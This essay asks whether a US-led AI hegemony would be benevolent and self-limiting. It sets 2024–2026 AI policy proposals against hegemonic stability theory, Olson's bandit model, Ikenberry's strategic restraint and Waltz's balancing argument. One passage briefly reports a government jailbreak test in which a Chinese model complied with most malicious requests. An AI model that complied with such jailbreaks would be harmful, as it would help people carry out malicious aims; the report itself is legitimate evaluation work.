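# Would a US-led AI hegemony be benevolent and self-limiting?

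## The claim and how it can be tested

The United States has the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and some American officials, company heads and strategists want it to pull much further ahead. They argue that advanced AI will determine which countries hold military and economic power, that a democracy should hold that power, and that the United States, alone or with allies, is best placed to seek it. They usually add or assume that the United States would use such a lead well and accept limits on it.

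That last assumption has two parts, that American dominance would be good for other countries and that something would still restrain Washington if it wanted to behave badly. The first can be true without the second, as with a kind king who has no parliament to restrain him. People who ask whether American dominance would be good also tend to end up asking whether it would be better than Chinese dominance, which is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

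### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build the most capable AI models). Much of his October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", was about medicine and poverty, and Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, welcomed the optimism from someone with a reputation for gloom. The part on peace and governance was more confrontational. Amodei wanted democracies to form an "entente", a coalition that would secure the supply of chips, gain a clear military advantage through AI, and share the benefits with countries willing to back it. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reported that others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks it is against American interests,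 whatever one's politics.

The Trump administration put it more bluntly in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan describes a race "to achieve global dominance" and calls for turning the present lead into "an enduring global alliance". The president's preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, refers to "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", Asia Times reported. Allies have a role, though not quite an equal one, since the government meant to "induce key allies" to adopt export controls that complement its own, according to MeriTalk.

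By June 2026 Amodei had set out a fuller design in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed a coalition whose members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also test dangerous models to compatible standards, defend one another, help bring the benefits to developing countries, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would make membership steadily more attractive and exclusion less attractive until, ideally, the whole world had joined. This is the strongest form of the claim, because it offers something to outsiders and puts a condition on members' conduct. Amodei did not say who would enforce that condition against the largest member.

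Heads of government heard the idea the same month, at the Group of Seven summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. At a closed lunch on June 17 attended by President Trump, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the leaders to back a US-led effort to govern AI through shared international rules. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei asked for coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a common framework for controlling access to the strongest models. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a standing international body that would set testing standards, analyze risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was open to the US taking the lead. OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is not a neutral source, said that leaders from other countries did not dispute American primacy.

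The pitch produced nothing binding. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) traces the account of it to two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI, but the G7 has no formal powers, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026). Five days before the lunch, Washington had barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Carney's conclusion that countries need to "build out and diversify". So Carney was hedging against American leadership in the same week that he was ready to accept it. Meanwhile, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organization open to every country.

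The United States has an enormous lead over China in computing power but a small one in the AI models themselves. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* put the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the pooled power of the chips that train and run AI) at about 75 percent in May 2025, against 15 percent for China. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic put the gap between models at several months or more in May 2026, and *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), by Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, also counted it in months. Drexel thinks neither side is likely to get far enough ahead for hegemony. Anthropic, which would profit from the policies it recommends, thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if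 Washington closes the loopholes. The claim is about a lead that does not exist yet, so American conduct in 2026 shows only how the country behaves when it is a few months ahead.

### Hegemony, benevolence and self-limitation

Hegemony here means that one state is strong enough to set the main rules other states live under. A technological lead alone does not give a state that power. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union continued to follow its own rules and built a bomb too.

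Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, is harder to classify. Seven countries, including the United States, signed its declaration in December 2025, and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by the following August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, as Washington does. Governments chose to sign, and China stands outside, although the American ambassador's description of the group when India joined does sound like hegemony: "the coalition that will define the 21st century economic and technological order" (Bloomberg, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). Setting rules for states that accept them willingly is influence, which becomes hegemony when a state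 can no longer refuse without serious harm to itself.

A hegemony is benevolent if it leaves other states better off than they would be without it, by their own standards as well as the hegemon's. It is coercive if the dominant state makes others bear the burden of its order or bends the rules for its own gain. Neither definition depends on motive. In a 1953 speech, President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, an offer to help other countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The speech laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Drexel points out that it was also a public relations victory that drew the Soviets into an expensive contest to build reactors abroad. The scheme was benevolent if the countries that took up the offer were better off by their own standards, whatever else Eisenhower wanted from it.

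The phrase "by their own standards" is hard to apply because a government and its citizens may judge the same outcome differently. Anthropic imagines a good 2028 in which American AI is the backbone of the global economy. A government that had hoped to build its own industry might count that as a loss even if its citizens got better medicine, and an autocrat's standards may differ from those of the people he rules. There is no formula for resolving these differences, but one can at least ask the people concerned instead of inferring their welfare from American intentions.

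A state is self-limiting if it is bound by limits that hold even when it would prefer to ignore them. The term is a little misleading, because self-control doesn't count. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it lasts only as long as its signatories want it to. It would start to qualify as such a limit if Congress wrote it into law and a court then enforced it against a company or president who no longer wanted to follow it.

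### Three reasons for holding back

When a strong state does not take an action that would benefit it, its leaders may have chosen not to, lacked the means, or been stopped by someone else. These three cases look the same from a distance, and much loose argument about American restraint comes from confusing them.

The Trump administration had asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before release. It dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The reversal was likely a choice. If officials simply changed their minds, that counts in favor of benevolence, but it is not evidence of a limit, because they could change their minds again.

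A state shows restraint only when it could have acted and chose not to. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier partly by smuggling chips, training on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers that American export law does not reach, and harvesting the outputs of American models. Washington tried to set these labs back and only partly succeeded, so their closeness is not evidence of American restraint. Mistaking inability for restraint is especially serious here because a large AI lead would give the United States means it used to lack.

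That leaves the cases where a court, a legislature, an ally or a company got in the way. An ally could do so over chip controls. Firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the supply chain that American firms do not, so Washington needs those governments to cooperate, which is presumably why officials wrote of inducing them. If one of them refused and held out against American pressure, that would be evidence of self-limitation in the strict sense. Only obstruction by somebody else shows that a limit binds, though voluntary restraint does support the broader claim that American power would be benign.

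Real cases are harder to classify. A president who drops a plan because the lawyers expect to lose in court has made a choice, but he made it because of the court, so the case counts as one where somebody stopped him. The reversal over Britain's testers might count as one too, if it came from pressure by the British government or the companies. It helps to ask what a government with the same means and worse intentions would have done in the same situation.

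### The premises

The full claim breaks into four statements:

1. The United States would want to use the lead well.
2. Institutions at home would stop a government that did not.
3. Other states could object effectively.
4. All this would hold for as long as the lead lasts.

If every future US government meant well, nobody would need to stop one. If some did not, either American institutions or foreign governments would have to stop them, and one of the two might be enough. So the claim could still hold if allies were powerless, provided the courts and Congress still worked. Evidence only that Americans mean well would not establish that the hegemony would be self-limiting.

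Amodei's proposals are at least specific about good intentions. According to The Decoder's summary of his January 2026 essay, he said democracies should never use domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. But these are one executive's wishes. The White House described the prize as flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people", which leaves open how everyone else would benefit, if at all.

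The doubt about American institutions comes from the claim's own supporters. Amodei writes that existing legal and constitutional protections are not fully equipped for powerful AI, which could let someone gain enormous power while bypassing democratic oversight. His example is a drone army that obeys unlawful orders to which trained soldiers might object. Anthropic makes the same point about China, where the need for human enforcers has historically limited repression. If machines can remove that limit in China, they can also remove it in the United States. Amodei proposes making autonomous weapons respond to courts and legislatures, banning their domestic use, and ending the government's bulk purchases of personal data for surveillance. The second premise therefore describes a country he hopes for, as he acknowledges.

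The labs also disagree about how much power the American state should have. By mid-July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan with the United States in charge and independent testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found them divided over Washington's power, with Amodei favoring a federal agency that could block a release. This would check the companies but leave open the question of who would check the agency, though Amodei does ask for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

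Foreign objection has a similar problem. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told Chan that Europe, Canada and others could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. As a coalition makes life outside it less attractive, dissent inside it becomes riskier. A member can keep its full legal sovereignty and still have very little leverage. The week after the summit the EU joined Pax Silica, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a source of prosperity and economic security. That may be right, but we would also expect a buyer with few other sellers to sign, so the signature alone cannot show which reason led the EU to join.

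The last premise, about duration, is easy to overlook. Suppose, for illustration, that each four-year presidential term carries a 10 percent chance of a government that would abuse the lead and that nobody could stop. Over five terms, the chance of at least one such government is about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). The exact figure depends on the assumed risk per term, but the total rises with each term. The longer and more secure the lead, the less the case can rest on whoever happens to be in office.

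### Compared with what?

Even if all four premises looked weak, that would not mean the United States should give up its lead. The journalist Robert Wright, for instance, doubts American benevolence because of the country's conduct since 1991. Such doubts do not show that a Chinese lead, a contested race or shared control would be better.

Supporters' strongest argument is that a US lead would be safer than the alternatives, which could be true even if Washington were thoroughly selfish. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push labs in both countries to release models without proper safety work, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards),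 a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

But Anthropic compares only two futures. In one, America and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, China is close behind and gaining markets abroad. Anthropic doesn't consider shared control, except as talks on safety that a large American lead would supposedly make easier. In its introduction, the company warns of China catching up and even overtaking America, yet its bad scenario has Chinese models a few months behind, which is about where Anthropic says they are now. So it is comparing an American lead with something like the present, though its language suggests a comparison with Chinese rule.

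It also matters whose welfare is at stake. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in *Current Affairs*, objects to sorting countries into good democracies and bad autocracies. It argues that foreigners should ask whether a state is aggressive, since a government can oppress its own people while leaving other countries alone, and a democracy can invade its neighbors. This argument is correct but incomplete. Elections at home are not by themselves evidence of good conduct abroad, but a government can also spread repression without invading anyone. Anthropic points to Chinese exports of surveillance technology that help other autocrats stifle dissent, so a Chinese lead could hurt people well outside China even without a war.

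Whether a finding counts against American dominance depends on the alternative. For example, a finding that Washington can cut an ally off from the best models overnight counts against dominance when the alternative is shared control, under which no single government could do that. It probably also does when the alternative is a contested race, since a buyer with two suppliers can bargain. It may not when the alternative is a Chinese lead, because Beijing might do the same or worse, but judging that would require evidence about Beijing. A finding about American power is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative, whichever side it seems to favor.

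## Why a dominant state might serve others out of self-interest

The first premise, that the United States would want to use its lead well, could be true even if Americans are not unusually kind. A merchant who owns half the ships in a harbor has good reason to pay for a lighthouse, even though everyone else's ships will use it too. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have argued over whether powerful states behave like that merchant. They were writing about trade and money, so only some of their reasoning applies to AI.

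### One country pays for everyone

Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped to prepare the Marshall Plan, made the argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). He concluded that the slump that began in 1929 went so deep and lasted so long because no country was in charge. Britain was willing to stabilize the world economy but no longer able to, while the United States was able but unwilling. Kindleberger wrote that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer." *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) lists the three tasks he gave the stabilizing country: keeping its market fairly open to imports, making long-term loans abroad during downturns, and supplying short-term finance in a crisis.

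All of this costs money, and Kindleberger expected the leader to pay more than its share. He regarded stability as a public good, meaning that the provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one country's use does not leave less for others. Countries benefit whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to let the others pay. His solution was a country big enough to pay even when others did not. The political scientist Robert Keohane, who did not believe the theory, named it "hegemonic stability" in 1980.

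Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner soon recast Kindleberger's argument around national self-interest. Both were realists, scholars who explain world politics by the power and interests of states. Gilpin later recalled that Kindleberger had seen America pursuing "cosmopolitan goals", whereas he and Krasner thought it was pursuing its own. In Gilpin's account, the strongest states build an international order to advance their interests, and rising powers try to rewrite it once they stand to gain more than they lose. Such a hegemon may force markets open for its own security, or threaten to cut off trade and investment until others help to pay. Gilpin still thought America's self-serving order had been good for the world.

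Krasner (1976) argues in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that a dominant state wants open trade because it raises the state's income, speeds its growth while its lead is increasing, and adds to its political power. A large, advanced economy loses less than its partners do if trade stops, so the dominant state can threaten to cut them off. Small countries join despite this threat because they gain so much from trade and would have little power in any case.

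Krasner added that, over the long run, free movement of capital and technology gives competitors the knowledge to build rival industries, and that a very large state escapes this only by keeping its technological lead. On that reasoning, an AI hegemon should sell its products widely but guard the means of making them, which is roughly what Washington does when it promotes American AI abroad and restricts chip exports. In the theory as *The lack of a Big Bully* (van Ham, 1992) describes it, smaller states gain relatively more from the order than the hegemon does, which contributes to the hegemon's decline. Because a benevolent hegemon helps others catch up, strategists who want the American lead to last would have to prevent some of that.

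The historical record only partly supports the theory. Krasner compared six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, looking at tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far trade was concentrated within regional blocs. According to Cohen, Krasner's argument explained three of the six. The economist Barry Eichengreen examined the gold standard, the interwar years and the postwar dollar system, and found evidence both for and against the theory. The United States fits the theory poorly in the interwar years, since it raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, when, according to Kindleberger, it could have led. Krasner blamed domestic groups that earlier policies had strengthened, and thought such groups had kept both Britain and the United States from adjusting policy to suit the national interest. The argument from self-interest assumes that a hegemon can act on its interests, which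 is not always true.

### When paying alone makes sense

Kindleberger's argument rests on logic that the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a public good costs *C* and is worth *B* to all states together, and one state receives a share *s* of the benefit. That state gains by paying the whole cost alone if *sB* is greater than *C*.

If a good is worth 250 to the world and costs 100, a state that receives half the benefit, or 125, gains 25 by paying the whole cost itself, and everyone else gets the other 125 for free. A state that receives 30 percent gets only 75, so it does not pay, even though the world as a whole would gain 150. A state profits from paying alone only if its share exceeds 40 percent. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, cite a similar argument by Olson and Richard Zeckhauser that the largest member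 of an alliance tends to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

The best reason to expect good behavior from a selfish AI hegemon is that it may gain enough from solving a global problem to pay the whole cost itself. If a badly controlled AI system or an engineered pandemic could do damage everywhere, a dominant United States would suffer much of that damage and would gain by paying for prevention even if nobody helped. This reasoning is less encouraging for problems that mostly affect other people. Suppose ending some tropical crop disease would cost 100 and produce benefits worth 250. If Americans would receive 2 percent of those benefits, their share would be worth 5, and self-interest alone would not lead the United States to spend the 100.

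Even a state that does pay will usually provide too little. If it can choose how much to spend, a state that receives half the benefit will stop when another dollar would bring the world less than two dollars of benefit, because its half would be worth less than the dollar it spent.

### Withholding, charging and sharing

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) distinguished the benevolent version of the theory from the coercive one and attacked their shared assumptions that the benefits at stake are public goods and that states cannot act collectively without a hegemon. Free trade illustrates the problem with the first assumption, because a country can exclude a partner by setting a tariff against it alone. Hausken and Plümper argue that trade is neither a purely public nor a purely private good, because excluding a country takes a political decision and costly monitoring.

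Many benefits of AI are easier to withhold than trade is. A company that runs its model in its own data centers can refuse a foreign customer by closing an account, and the US government can bar foreigners altogether, as it did in June 2026. The main benefits fall roughly into the following groups.

| Benefit | Can the provider withhold it? | Does one user leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a worldwide AI accident or pandemic | No | No |
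| Published safety research or scientific results | Not after publication | No |
| Models whose weights anyone can download | Not after release | No, though running them takes chips |
| Access to a model in the provider's data centers | Yes | Somewhat, when computing power is short |
| Advanced chips | Yes, apart from smuggling | Yes |
| New medicines | Yes, through patents or control of supply | Doses yes, the formula no |
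| Military or cyber protection | Often, country by country | Sometimes |

Olson's condition predicts generosity only where the hegemon cannot help itself without helping everyone. The hegemon might also choose to create a public good by publishing research or releasing a model, but it could instead keep these private. Amodei's coalition depends largely on benefits that it can withhold, though they may still help members a lot.

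A hegemon that cannot exclude others from a benefit may still be able to make them pay for it. In the example above, the state with half the benefit could use threats to collect 60 from the rest. They would still be 65 better off than without the good, so the hegemony would be both coercive and benevolent. If it collected 130, they would be 5 worse off, and the hegemony would be coercive but no longer benevolent. Taxing others can also increase the supply of the good. The state with 30 percent of the benefit would not pay for the good alone, but it will provide it if it can extract a little more than 25 from the rest. Whether other countries lose from coercion therefore depends on how much the hegemon takes, and whether anything limits the amount.

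Snidal's second objection was that a small group of states can also provide the benefit. Two states that each receive 30 percent of the benefit will each refuse to pay 100 alone, but if they split the cost, they pay 50 each and receive 75. The economist Thomas Schelling had described groups like this, small enough that each member can make its contribution conditional on the others'. Snidal concluded from formal models that, contrary to the theory, a hegemon's decline can produce more total benefit and a fairer distribution of it. A simpler calculation than Snidal's shows how the total could rise. Together the two states receive 60 percent of the benefit, so they keep spending until another dollar brings the world about $1.67, whereas a single state that receives half stops at two dollars. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought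 Snidal had defended the point badly but supported it with their own model.

If this is right, the world does not need a single AI leader just to get safety standards or protection against pandemics. A few governments could provide them if each could check whether the others were contributing. Checking may be hard for the US and China, but this is a practical obstacle that better verification could reduce.

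Keohane went further in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that two or more states can sustain cooperation together and that institutions built under a hegemon can survive its decline. According to van Ham, he and Joseph Nye had already argued that some international arrangements become more or less independent of the state that set them up and may even work against it. On this view, the state stays because its interests have become entangled with everyone else's and it probably lacks the power to build a replacement. Neorealists, who explain behavior by the distribution of power among states, replied that the state would simply leave.

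It is hard to say who won the debate, because the American decline that prompted it was smaller than most participants believed. Keohane eventually conceded that his title was premature. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (Bailin 2001), however, argues that a group of great powers took over the American role in the mid-1970s. If so, the later decades were a success for shared leadership. But part of Keohane and Nye's reasoning applies only to a weakened hegemon. A United States far ahead in AI could build a replacement for any arrangement it disliked, and would have less reason to stay in it.

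### The bandit who settles down

Besides providing public goods, a strong state might also limit what it takes from others out of self-interest. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed his subjects heavily but also fought off roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, since the next one will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who stays and keeps the others out can steal again next year, so he gains by taking only part of what people produce and by keeping order, which lets them produce more. Olson called this stake in the territory an "encompassing interest".

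A settled bandit still raises taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that his revenue would fall. A ruling majority stops sooner because its members also earn market income, which falls when the economy shrinks. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that one with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself.

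An invented example makes the mechanism clearer. Let output be 100(1 − *t*) when the tax rate is *t*, so that higher taxes discourage production, and let the ruler own a share *F* of whatever is left after tax. The ruler's income is then

100(1 − *t*)[*t* + *F*(1 − *t*)],

and for *F* up to one half the rate that maximizes it is (1 − 2*F*)/(2 − 2*F*). A ruler with no stake sets a tax of 50 percent, output falls to 50, and the subjects keep 25. With a stake of 0.3 the best rate is about 29 percent and the subjects keep about 36. At 0.5 the ruler takes no tax at all, output is 100, and the subjects keep 50. His character is the same in all three cases, and only his stake in their work has changed.

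Between countries, the "tax" might be an inflated price for AI services or a trade concession extracted by threat, and the stake would be whatever Americans earn from foreign prosperity through exports and investment. But the majority governing the United States consists of Americans, who earn only part of the world's income. Olson's general rule is that a ruling group stops taking when the total loss per dollar gained reaches the reciprocal of its share of income. Cohen puts the American share of world output at one-third in 1950 and under a quarter by the mid-1970s. A quarter is a generous estimate of the American stake in foreign output, since many losses abroad would never reach Americans, but even at a quarter they would gain by taking until the world lost four dollars for each dollar they received. By the same rule, a lobby with 1 percent of the national income would keep taking until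 the country lost a hundred dollars for each dollar the lobby gained. Export policy written for one industry could therefore be much harsher on foreigners than policy written for Americans as a whole.

### When machines do the producing

Olson's account depends on the ruler needing other people's work. He wrote that an autocrat with "no reason to consider the future output of the society at all" has the incentives of a roving bandit, but he was thinking of rulers who expected to lose power soon. Advanced AI could give even a secure ruler the same incentives if machines produced what he wanted without anyone else's help.

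Extra income alone would not lead the ruler to tax his subjects more or less. Suppose the ruler in the example has a stake of 0.3 and his machines produce another 900 regardless of what his subjects do. His best tax rate is still 29 percent, because a little more or less revenue matters to him as much as before. But his subjects now supply under 4 percent of his income, so he could ruin them for the sake of some other goal and lose little income. Olson thought the harm autocrats do to society arose mostly from their appetites for military power, prestige and territory, and extra income would not remove those goals.

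The ruler's incentives change more sharply if machines and people compete for the same land, electricity or minerals. He earns about 36 in all by leaving his subjects at work. If machines could use the same resources to produce 60, and he kept all of it, he would gain by pushing his subjects aside, even though total output would fall from about 71 to 60 and they would be left with nothing. A stake of 0.5 would not protect them either, because it would bring him only 50, less than the 60 he would get from the machines.

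The United States is a long way from this. It still relies on its allies for chipmaking, and its AI companies want foreign customers, which gives other countries some protection for as long as the dependence lasts. A country whose machines produced almost everything could support others at little sacrifice, but that support would depend on goodwill, which Olson's argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The larger the AI lead, the less people outside the United States can rely on his argument.

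### Giving up some power to keep the rest

Olson also argued that absolute rulers struggle to make promises people believe. Rulers gain from being believed, because people who fear confiscation invest less. But nobody can enforce a promise against a ruler who can overrule every judge, so nobody fully believes it. A hegemon has much the same problem with other states.

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry proposed a way around it in *After Victory* (2001), which examines the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the end of the Cold War. He called it strategic restraint: a strong state binds itself by rules now so that others will accept its leadership for longer. The reasoning runs in steps:

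1. A war leaves one state far stronger than the rest. The others fear that it will either dominate them or abandon them.
2. The winner could exploit its position at once, but it would have to keep coercing people who resented it, and it expects its advantage to shrink.
3. So it offers a bargain. It accepts rules and gives weaker states a say, and they accept an order that suits its long-term interests.
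4. Governments and companies build their plans around the institutions, which makes leaving expensive for everyone, including the leader.
5. When its power declines, the order it designed is still there.

The offer must also be believable, and Ikenberry argued that democracy helps make it so. Foreign governments can watch the debates in an open political system and lobby within it, so a turn against them is less likely to take them by surprise. He thought this openness, together with a web of institutions, had kept relations among the industrial democracies stable despite extreme differences in power.

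A state strong enough to make the rules can also drop them, as the United States has done by withdrawing from treaties. Ikenberry answered this objection in the 1990s in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*. He pointed out that neorealists had expected multilateral alliances to lose influence once the Soviet threat was gone, but the alliances had kept it, which he credited to the binding effect of institutions. Their survival is evidence against the view that only a common enemy held them together. It is weaker evidence that they bound Washington, which may have stayed because they were useful and not very burdensome. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reexamined the argument in light of later events, including the Iraq War.

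Roland (2003), reviewing the book, closed by reminding American leaders who chafe at institutions that these restraints have made their power durable and acceptable. The advice is sensible, but leaders can ignore it. Restraint of this kind therefore begins as a choice, and it becomes a limit only if the fourth step works and leaving really is too damaging.

A large AI lead would weaken the bargain by giving the leader less reason to expect decline. Suppose that, over twenty years, restraint makes the leader give up 10 units of benefit a year while it is dominant and brings it 6 a year afterward. If dominance lasts five years, the leader gives up 50 and gains 90, but if it lasts fifteen, the leader gives up 150 and gains 30. The numbers are invented, but the direction follows from Ikenberry's reasoning that a state has more reason to bind itself when it expects its lead to fade. Automated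 enforcement might also let the leader coerce others with fewer resources. The best time to ask Washington for binding commitments would therefore be while its lead is still small.

US commitments could also become less credible. A foreign government can follow a debate in Congress over tariffs and hire lobbyists to take part, but it can't follow a classified AI program, or a model that a company keeps for internal use, as closely.

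## Whether unbalanced power is dangerous even in benign hands

A foreign government that cannot inspect an American AI program has to guess what Washington will do with it. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, thought guesses about intentions were a poor basis for security. In essays throughout the 1990s, he argued that other countries had reason to fear American power even if Americans meant well, and that they would eventually build a counterweight.

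### Waltz's premises

The argument, which Waltz set out in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), runs roughly as follows:

1. No authority stands above states, so a wronged state has nobody to appeal to.
2. Intentions change, and today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy.
3. Other states cannot check future intentions in advance. They will worry about what a dominant state might do later even if it behaves with restraint now.
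4. A state without a counterweight tends to overreach. It takes on too many tasks abroad, and because nothing serious threatens it, its policy becomes erratic.
5. Weaker states therefore try to restore a balance of power by arming or by forming alliances.

Waltz accepted that the United States meant well. He thought it would frighten others anyway, because powerful states define peace and justice to their own liking. America's founders had warned against power without checks and balances, and he asked why such power should be any safer between countries than within one.

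The first three premises are hard to dispute, since no president can promise how a successor will behave. But past conduct is some evidence, so a government that has dealt with Washington for fifty years has some basis for predicting US behavior.

Waltz's fourth premise is weaker. His main example was Bosnia, where the United States failed to respond to genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole made it an issue in the coming presidential election. Waltz argued that without a Soviet threat to focus on, domestic politics and ambition were driving policy. In a special issue of *World Politics* (2009), Jack Snyder, Robert Shapiro and Yaeli Bloch-Elkon suggested how this could lead to war. A dominant state can use force at little immediate risk, so the costs of a war are mostly indirect and distant. Those costs are easy to dispute, which helps a determined group in government that wants to fight.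 But a rival superpower did not keep the United States out of Vietnam, and fear of that rival was much of the reason it went in, so overreach must have causes besides the lack of a rival.

### Why a leader changes its own rules

Jervis (2006), in *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, asked why the United States was behaving like a revolutionary power, fighting a preventive war in Iraq and trying to make other countries democratic. It was at the top of the international order and gained the most from it, so one might have expected it to defend that order.

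Part of Jervis's answer was opportunity, because no equal stood in the way, but he also thought dominance makes a state feel less safe. A hegemon has interests everywhere, so trouble anywhere seems to concern it. Once it has imposed order in its own zone, whatever lies outside looks threatening, and pushing the frontier outward only creates a new one. Rome never found stable frontiers, and the British Empire expanded further than intended partly because it had trouble keeping order around its trading posts. Jervis thought the United States has a frontier too, but an ideological one.

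The same reasoning explains why a hegemon resists law. Legal rules apply equally to everyone, but a hegemon sees itself as having a special job. If its troops do the most difficult fighting, they are the most likely to face the International Criminal Court. A United States that took on the policing of dangerous AI could sincerely make a similar case for exempting its own laboratories from inspection.

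However, the United States was just as dominant in the 1990s, when George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton mostly used force to preserve existing arrangements. Jervis attributed the later change partly to the September 11 attacks and to George W. Bush's religious convictions and personality. In his 2009 *World Politics* article, he again considered both the distribution of power and the character of the country and its leaders. He also denied that standard balance-of-power reasoning implies a coalition against the dominant state, which conflicts with Waltz's fifth premise. So dominance makes it easier for a government to rewrite the rules, but whether it does so depends a good deal on who is in office.

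### Weak states with no patron

Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) examines which wars a single great power makes more likely. It divides all other states into major powers, which can deter even the United States, and minor powers, which cannot. It counts the other eight nuclear-armed states as major powers. Great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but two other kinds of war remain. If the great power stays involved in a region, it is likely to fight minor powers that resist it. If it withdraws, states there may fight one another.

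During the Cold War, a weak state in a dispute with one superpower could hope for protection from the other. With only one great power, it has no potential protector, a position Monteiro calls "extreme self-help". It therefore tries to arm itself, ideally with nuclear weapons. The dominant state sees this as a threat to the existing order and demands that the weak state stop. Giving in would leave the weak state defenseless, so it may prefer to risk a war, and the dominant state may attack before the weapons are ready. This can happen even if the dominant state wants only to keep things as they are, because the weak state cannot be sure that the dominant state will never want more.

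A hypothetical example shows why the lack of a patron matters. Suppose a weak government sees a 2 percent chance each year that the dominant state will attack it, or about 45 percent over thirty years. Building a nuclear deterrent would take three years and raise the yearly risk to 10 percent during that time, for a total of about 27 percent, but the finished deterrent would end the danger. Arming is therefore safer over the thirty years, although it makes an attack much more likely in the short run. If a patron cut the yearly risk of staying unarmed to 0.5 percent, the thirty-year total would be about 14 percent, and the government would be safer not arming.

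Monteiro's cases fit this pattern to varying degrees. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia counted on Russia during the Kosovo war in 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that they had nuclear weapons. But the Gulf War began when Iraq invaded Kuwait, a much weaker neighbor. The lack of a second great power left Iraq without a protector, but it also allowed Kuwait to be rescued. The theory applies to weak states that defy the hegemon, and weak states on good terms with it may be safer than before.

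Monteiro thought an American withdrawal would keep the United States out of wars but make wars among other countries more likely. His later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, concludes that American preponderance could last but would probably produce frequent conflict.

### The rivals who did not appear

Waltz had expected American dominance to be brief. In the best-known reply, *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, William Wohlforth (1999) argued that it was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal. He reasoned that states compete for leadership when they have some chance of winning. Once the strongest state's lead is large enough, the others do better to cooperate with it than to oppose it. They also have less reason to quarrel among themselves, because the leader can decide the outcome by taking sides.

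Wohlforth later added that states care about status for its own sake. He thought they fight over it most when they are closely matched and their ranking is unclear, so they have less to dispute when power is very unequal.

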